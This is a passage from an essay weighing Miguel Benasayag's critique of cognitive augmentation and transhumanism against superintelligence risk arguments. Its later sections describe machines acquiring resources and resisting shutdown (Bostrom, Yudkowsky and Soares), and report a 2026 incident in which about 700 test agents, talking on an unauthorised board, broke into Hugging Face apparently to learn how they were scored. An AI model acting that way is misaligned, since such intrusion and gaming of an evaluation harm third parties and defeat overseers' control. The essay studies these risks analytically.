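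Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They also point out that lower connectivity could reflect less attention or motivation. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who had no help, which is the biggest problem for the idea that delegation itself does the damage. It is also unsurprising that people struggle to quote sentences they did not write. The study recorded brain activity, not anatomy, so it could not have shown atrophy.

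*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) offers much better evidence of a weaker skill. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, people performed better while they had AI help. When they then had to work alone, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Because the help was assigned at random, the result cannot be due to weaker people choosing to use AI. Liu suspects that quick answers teach people to expect quick answers. If so, their willingness to struggle with a problem changes first, and that may be much easier to reverse than the loss of brain tissue.

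There are also signs of the effect outside the laboratory. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Other things also changed for students in those years, so this is weaker evidence of a cause than Liu's trials.

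How people use the tool seems to matter a great deal. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) concludes from earlier research that help can benefit learners when it supports their understanding, but harms them when it replaces the mental work they would have learned from. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people are less likely to hand over the work when feedback makes them think about how they are using an assistant. These findings fit Benasayag's contrast between hybridisation and colonisation quite well, and they add a test it lacked, which is whether the person still does the work that builds the skill. But they also mean that the harm depends on how people design and use the machine, not on delegation itself.

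### A memory that forgets

Benasayag's argument about memory does not depend on atrophy. He told Pratiques about two research programmes that aimed to modify memories, one in Buenos Aires using a beta blocker and one in California using electrical changes to neurons. He thinks such projects confuse memory with recall. A healthy memory does three things that a hard disk does not:

- It selects what to keep, according to the person's own history and the society around them.
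- It alters memories by connecting them with other ones.
- It forgets whole stretches of the past.

He says this living memory keeps someone the same person over the years. Unlimited recall would therefore be a kind of psychosis. Erasing bad memories would turn the person into a patched-together aggregate with no identity of its own. It would also destroy something valuable, because a terrible experience can later become a "treasure".

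Benasayag is right that human memory doesn't work like a disk, and his point about perfect recall is persuasive. But if a person with a healthy memory survives forgetting whole stretches of the past, losing one more memory cannot by itself destroy anyone's identity. He would have to say that it matters who chooses which memories are lost. Ordinary forgetting follows from a person's whole life, while a technician would delete whatever hurts at the moment. That is a good reason for caution, especially with memories that shaped much of what someone later did.

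It is a weaker reason to refuse treatment to someone kept awake every night by a memory. Dulling that memory would count as repair under Benasayag's own distinction between repair and augmentation. He survived torture, so he does not speak lightly when he says that the worst experience can become a treasure, but for some people it never does.

### Limits and meaning

Benasayag's broader reason for distrusting augmentation is that meaning depends on limits. He described a conference in Nice where the other speakers were impressed that a computer had beaten a professional at the board game go. He answered that a lift carries far more weight than a man, and nobody concludes that it has replaced him. In his view the computer had never played go at all, because it had no desire or need to play. He says that something has meaning only if it matters to a limited living being, and that something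 that can be extended and modified without end has no meaning. The other speakers replied that they would have to model meaning too.

He told Traces that a limit is the condition of life rather than a barrier to it, since people are limited by having points of view, attachments and responsibilities. He is partly right, because choosing one career or one partner matters partly because nobody has time for all of them. But the argument shows only that people need some limits, not that they need the ones they have now. Someone who lived to 150 with an excellent memory would still be in one place at a time and have to choose. People have already pushed back many limits, such as early death and illiteracy, without any obvious loss of meaning.

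Benasayag needs a way to tell which limits matter. He came closest to offering one in the talk that UP Magazine reported, where he called for "red lights" rather than "walls", meaning pauses to observe what an innovation does to the body before going further. This is sensible, but many supporters of enhancement could accept it.

### "Where is the problem?"

Benasayag says he expected neuroscientists to dispute the details of *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* when it came out, but they agreed with him. They told him that the brain would become simpler because machines connected to it would do part of its work, and asked why that was a problem. He found this worse than disagreement. He does not name the neuroscientists, and the story is his own account, so it adds no evidence for atrophy, but their question is a good one.

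The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had already given it a theoretical basis in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that it is part of his mind if he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without hesitation. On this view, a driver who relies on GPS has moved a skill to another part of an enlarged mind and need not have lost anything.

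In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), Clark applies the idea to systems like ChatGPT. He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains, bodies and tools, and that the fear of mental decline is as old as Plato's worries about writing. One of his examples is go, which Benasayag discussed in Nice. After computers surpassed the best go players, human players began to make more novel moves. Clark also thinks people will have to get better at judging when to trust a machine's output.

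Benasayag also denies that thinking happens only in the brain. If the body, language and culture also contribute to thought, it is not clear why a simpler brain should mean a diminished person. He even told Traces that after someone has delegated functions to machines, "everything remains", because a person is not a sum of functions. That is consistent with his view of organisms but hard to reconcile with the title of his book.

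His best reply is that the notebook belongs to Otto, whereas the GPS depends on satellites and companies that the driver doesn't control. He told Traces that people believe machines serve everyone when they actually serve those who govern them. GPS can also be unreliable. Dahmani and Bohbot mention Inuit travellers in northern Canada, who traditionally navigate by the wind, snowdrifts and stars. The most direct GPS route may be unsafe there, and relying on the device can be fatal if it breaks down. A traveller who has lost the old skill is then worse off, whether or not the device counts as part of the mind. But this is an argument for keeping some skills in reserve, and it applies much less to a tourist in Lyon.

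### A world of apartheid

Benasayag's last objection is political. He told Pratiques that enhancement is a project for a tiny minority, and that the enhanced man can only be "the man of apartheid", who treats other people and the living world as raw material. Laurent Alexandre once told an audience that they could live a thousand years. Benasayag spoke next and said that part of them perhaps could, but only by consuming all of Africa's raw materials. Benasayag and Ravet (2017), in *Le transhumanisme et l’Amérique du Sud*, connect this to neoliberalism, which in their account calls for a "modular" human being who can adapt to whatever production requires.

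The remark about Africa is effective, but the arithmetic is less clear. One person who lives a thousand years uses about as much as a dozen people who live eighty years each, one after another, at the same standard of living. Total consumption rises if long-lived people keep having children at the old rate, or if they are rich and consume far more than others. The damage would therefore come from wealth and birth rates, and longer lives would increase the effect of both.

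Some French transhumanists accept much of the worry about inequality. Benasayag says their talk of a "left-wing transhumanism" would be funny if the subject were not so serious. The French transhumanist association calls its position "technoprogressive". Two of its leading members, Marc Roux and Didier Coeurnelle, defend this position in *Technoprog* (2016), whose subtitle describes a transhumanism in the service of social progress. The *Technoprogressive Declaration*, which came out of a 2014 conference in Paris, calls the world unacceptably unequal and says human emancipation needs democracy as well as technology. On this view, if a treatment for ageing works, the fair response is to make it available to everyone.

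This answers the claim that enhancement must produce apartheid, since a public health service could provide the medical treatments to everyone. It does not show that governments will provide the treatments, and Benasayag has reason to doubt that they would do so worldwide. He would also say that people should not want what the technoprogressives are offering, even if it were available to all.

But that second answer weakens the charge of apartheid. If augmentation diminishes people, the poor are better off without it. To keep both objections, Benasayag has to say that augmentation diminishes the rich while giving them power over others. His examples suggest a different kind of inequality. He says that the people who build digital technology in Silicon Valley send their children to schools without screens, where they learn Latin and Greek, while less educated families don't know there is anything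 to avoid. He also told Liaudat that a boy in Jujuy, in northern Argentina, has the same interface on his phone as a boy in Zurich, though it has nothing to do with life in Jujuy.

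## How does his view compare with the fear of superintelligence?

Many researchers expect AI to outdo people at nearly every intellectual task and fear that people might then lose control of it. Benasayag also fears what AI will do, but he denies that a machine can outdo human intelligence, and he thinks the belief that it can is part of the danger. He does not appear to have responded in print to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the warnings of human extinction or the calls for a pause in AI development, so the comparison is not his own.

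### Go and the lift

Benasayag's case starts from the lift he brought up in Nice. He told Pratiques that the computer's victory at go was no surprise, since computers had been winning at chess for twenty years. But to play is to want to explore possibilities that have no immediate use. People share the need to play with animals and, according to some research, even with plants. The computer has no such need, and nothing in it could notice that a game is going on. It therefore can't win or lose, just as a lift has never beaten anyone at carrying suitcases. The defeated player was in Nice too, and was not at all upset, because he now worked for the company that made the machine. (This was probably Fan Hui, who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2015 and then advised the company.)

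Benasayag told Ravet that the computer simply functions, without purpose or intention. In his view, even a deep-learning system, which adjusts itself to new data, has no open exchange with the world, "not even with the table" it stands on.

If playing means what children and kittens do, he is right that AlphaGo never played. But under the rules of go, whoever controls more of the board wins, whether or not they want to, and by those rules the man lost. "Without purpose" is also ambiguous. AlphaGo had no wish to win, but it picked its moves by estimating which ones made winning more likely. When its opponent blocked one line, it switched to another, whereas a lift with a blocked shaft stops.

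### From commonplaces to new things

In the 2023 book, Benasayag and Pennisi make the stronger claim that ChatGPT can never stand at a frontier, not just that it hasn't yet. Their example of a frontier is the moment around 1900 when figurative painting stopped being the obvious choice for a painter. They argue that ChatGPT could not take part in such a change because it always looks for the best configuration of what already exists. It links "sky" to "blue" or "clouds" because the words often occur together, whereas the meaning of "woman" grew to include "engineer" and "feminist" through history and struggle.

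They admit that people work in much the same way when on autopilot, which is most of the time. In *Benasayag*, a sympathetic review of the Italian edition, Mazzeo (2024) quotes their view that the machine's "combinatory creativity" produces one commonplace after another, and adds that the machine's hypotheses are only recombinations.

He sounded different two years later in the conversation with Madrussan, published in the journal Paideutika (2025). He said that generative AI refutes the belief that only people can be creative, and he called its ability to produce something totally new astonishing. He also allowed that a machine might pose problems nobody had posed before, though only problems of "linear logic", in which each statement follows from the last. But he argued that whatever a machine makes has meaning only for the living, as a sunset does. Adding consciousness would change nothing,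 in his view, because it would be just one more app.

He did not present this as a change of mind, and part of it is not one. He had already said in the 2023 book that a machine can assemble verses about a sunset, but that they are a poem only for a living being. He did, however, give up, or at least stop defending, the idea that what machines produce must be stale. This made his position much harder to refute, because nothing a machine can do would disprove the claim that its work means nothing to it. For the same reason, the claim does not help predict what machines will be able to do.

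The mathematics of 2026 shows why the retreat was wise. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea that the machines mostly searched through combinations until they hit a counterexample, which would have fit the 2023 book.

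These results are hard to call commonplaces. They could still be recombinations, but only in a sense broad enough to cover most human proofs too. The remark about linear logic also looks weaker now, because although checking a proof is linear, finding one means guessing which ideas might help and abandoning most of them.

Benasayag's claim about frontiers still partly holds. People posed these problems and decided that they mattered, and a machine that solves them has not changed what mathematicians care about, as painters changed what painting was for. The results also do not refute his claim about meaning, since a proof may well mean nothing to the system that found it.

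### Intelligence without experience

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous starts from a definition of intelligence that leaves meaning out. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They imagine an agent that acts on an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

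Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. The formula makes the idea precise, but nobody can calculate the sum exactly because no program can find K in every case.

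By this measure, a lift and a program that only plays go both score close to zero, because each does well in very few environments. Legg and Hutter could therefore agree with Benasayag that a victory at go doesn't show general intelligence. But their reason would be that go is only one task, and a program that did well at enough other tasks would meet their objection. Their formula has no term for a body, a feeling or an understanding of what the rewards are for.

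In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) adds two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. The second is that very different goals call for similar means. A machine built to calculate pi would produce more digits if it had more computers and electricity, and no more digits if someone switched it off. If it is good at finding means to its goal, it will tend to acquire resources and prevent people from stopping it, though nobody gave it those aims.

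In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) explain why a superintelligence's goals are likely to be wrong. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They do not specify its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A superintelligence trained this way would probably pursue something nobody intended, and people would die because it used the resources they need to live. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine "wants" something, they mean that it steers towards a result, much as a chess program protects its queen.

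Benasayag's lift example does not answer this argument. Even if he reserves the words "play", "want" and "intelligence" for living beings, the argument still works with "steers towards" and "performs well". A lift doesn't want to go down, but it can crush someone standing underneath. The imagined machine would be much more dangerous than a lift because it would find a way round attempts to stop it, and that ability is also a matter of performance.

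Benasayag does point to one real difference between living beings and machines. He told Ravet that a living being has no objective except to live, or in Spinoza's phrase to "persevere in its being". Bostrom's machine would protect itself only as a means to something else. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a warning from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio about machines with "preservation goals" of their own. Benasayag would presumably deny that such a machine cared whether it went on existing, but anyone trying to switch it off would face the same resistance whether it cared or not.

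The argument depends on machines becoming far more capable, but it does not show that they will. Forecasters disagree about when that might happen. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, close to Kurzweil's date of 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

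### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the means-to-an-end part of the argument in existing systems. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, the agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers.

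Benasayag might object to the word "motive". One could instead say that the agents took steps that made them more likely to learn how the scoring worked. This description avoids psychology but doesn't change the fact that the agents broke into Hugging Face.

His point that a machine has no unity doesn't answer the fear either. He told Pratiques that no single thing in the computer could have beaten the go player, because a machine is only a set of assembled parts. But about 700 separate agents, passing messages on a board, carried out the attack together, even though they were clearly only an aggregate.

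In this case, agents pursued an intermediate aim by means that nobody had approved, so there is now an example of the part of Bostrom's argument that sounds most like science fiction. The case still falls far short of proving Yudkowsky and Soares right, because the agents were not superintelligent, people had given them a hacking task, and the incident doesn't show that they had any lasting goal of their own.

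### Machines that escape and people who adapt

Benasayag told Traces that intelligence in living beings is always an integration of the brain with reality, and that he would rather call AI "an interesting artefact". He accepts that AI can predict and calculate, so much of his disagreement with Legg and Hutter is about what the word "intelligence" should mean. They disagree more seriously about where the harm will come from.

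Benasayag comes closest to the fear of losing control in Rosaspina (2023), *Serve rientrare nella natura*, where he says that the algorithm behaves like a new species, too fast and powerful for human beings to control. Taken alone, that sentence could come from Yudkowsky and Soares, but he explained to Traces that he had in mind a loss of control like the one that followed the invention of farming. By his account, intensive cultivation at first killed a third of humanity, through deforestation and diseases such as plague and tuberculosis. Whether or not that figure is right, the crops had no aims of their own; people had taken up a powerful technique before they knew how to live with it.

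Benasayag told Parera and colleagues that species which evolve together hand functions over to each other, as people and dogs did, so "species" does not necessarily mean a rival. He worries about the algorithm because it took over so much within forty years, while writing had five thousand years to do so.

In his most recent interviews, Benasayag still sees the harm as coming through people adapting to machines that work as intended. In October 2026 he told Gareca (2026), in *Asimilarse al tiempo de la máquina es aplastar el tiempo biológico*, that people who adopt the machine's time crush biological and cultural time. The introduction to his interview with Brecha later that month says that AI is putting life as we know it at risk. That sounds closer to the extinction warnings, but the problem he names is a brain ever more separated from the body.

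Benasayag, who had fought the military regimes of Pinochet and Videla, told Madrussan that theirs were at least possible worlds, however hateful. He said the wholly algorithmic world that AI's visionaries propose is not possible, probably meaning that living beings could not live in it. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, but this is what frightens them, because such a world could still come about if nothing in it depended on people any longer.

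### Losing control without a revolt

Some of the literature on AI risk is much closer to Benasayag. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any machine plotting against them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
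2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. As they need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less leverage to object.
4. The changes reinforce one another. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers, for example, has less reason to protect workers from those companies.

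The end result could be a permanent loss of human influence, though each step looked sensible to whoever took it.

Benasayag had described something similar to Liaudat a year earlier. He said that macroprocesses have taken hold of people and that human life is no longer the central concern. When the new right promises that things will "go better", he said, it means better for the functioning of the system, in which a human being is one segment. In both accounts people hand over the power themselves, and neither account depends on a conscious machine or a rebellion.

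They differ over the cause. Benasayag mostly blames an ideology, the neoliberal and technophile belief that living beings are inferior machines. Kulveit and colleagues blame incentives, which would remain even if everybody gave up that belief. Benasayag told Madrussan that it is "aberrant" to talk of machines replacing people in their trades, because it treats a human being as an aggregate. But an employer can replace a translator without any theory of what translators are, as long as the software costs less and the customers don't leave. On this point I think Kulveit and colleagues have the better explanation, and the more worrying one, because incentives can't be removed by argument.

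The argument also depends on a premise that Benasayag resists. The process can run to completion only if machines can do most of what people do for economies and states, at least well enough for the people paying. If some of that work needs a living body with something at stake, people keep part of their leverage. His view of the body would then be reassuring, but he has not shown which jobs need such a body.

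In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether humans should hand power to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta said humans should stay in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

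Benasayag's work bears on that distinction, since driving with a machine's help is his standard example of how delegation begins. The evidence that delegation shrinks the brain is poor, but the political version of his worry doesn't depend on that claim. A society can hand over one task at a time until it has little left to govern. Someone worried about superintelligence would ask whether the machine's goals match those of the people it decides for. Benasayag would probably ask why anyone should let a machine decide when it has nothing to lose by being wrong, a worry that would remain even if engineers made the goals match.

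### Stopping it or living with it

People who fear superintelligence mostly want to slow it down or prevent it. According to Goertzel (2015), Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* for heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps for restricting it to a few government-approved researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that more than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

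Benasayag said it was impossible to stop the machines. He and Pennisi write that technophobia is not viable today, and neither is sympathy for the Luddites, who broke machines during the Industrial Revolution. They want people to use the machine in limited and deviant ways, for projects independent of its logic. Benasayag gave Madrussan the example of a teenager in love who asks ChatGPT what to do about Rosita. He said that forbidding this is futile, but the boy can treat the answer as raw material and work on it himself.

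Benasayag supports some regulation of technology. He spoke approvingly to Liaudat of limits on children's use, such as a French proposal to ban screens before the age of three and social networks before fifteen, and said the state has to protect people rather than the algorithmic economy.

When he said "impossible", he was talking about machines that people already live with, so his objection does not really answer the case for a pause. The people who signed the statement want companies not to build something that does not exist yet, and none of them wants to take away anyone's phone. A pause may be politically out of reach, but not because people are already hybridised with GPS.

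A pause would even suit him, because his main complaint about digital technology is that it comes too fast for brains and cultures to absorb. He and Pennisi retell a story from the Argentine philosopher Rodolfo Kusch about a community in Oruro, Bolivia, that was offered a lorry to carry its produce. The villagers accepted it on their own terms and in their own time, spending a month exorcising it before they would use it. An international moratorium would give people similar time to adapt, on a much larger scale.

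Neither side's remedy removes the danger the other fears. If engineers built a superintelligence that never deceived anyone and always stopped when told to, people might still hand it one decision after another and arrange their lives to suit it, and Benasayag would count that as colonisation. His own advice would not stop an AI system from doing harm. The boy can rewrite everything ChatGPT tells him about Rosita, and a village can stay offline until ten at night, but neither practice would have kept 700 agents out of Hugging Face.
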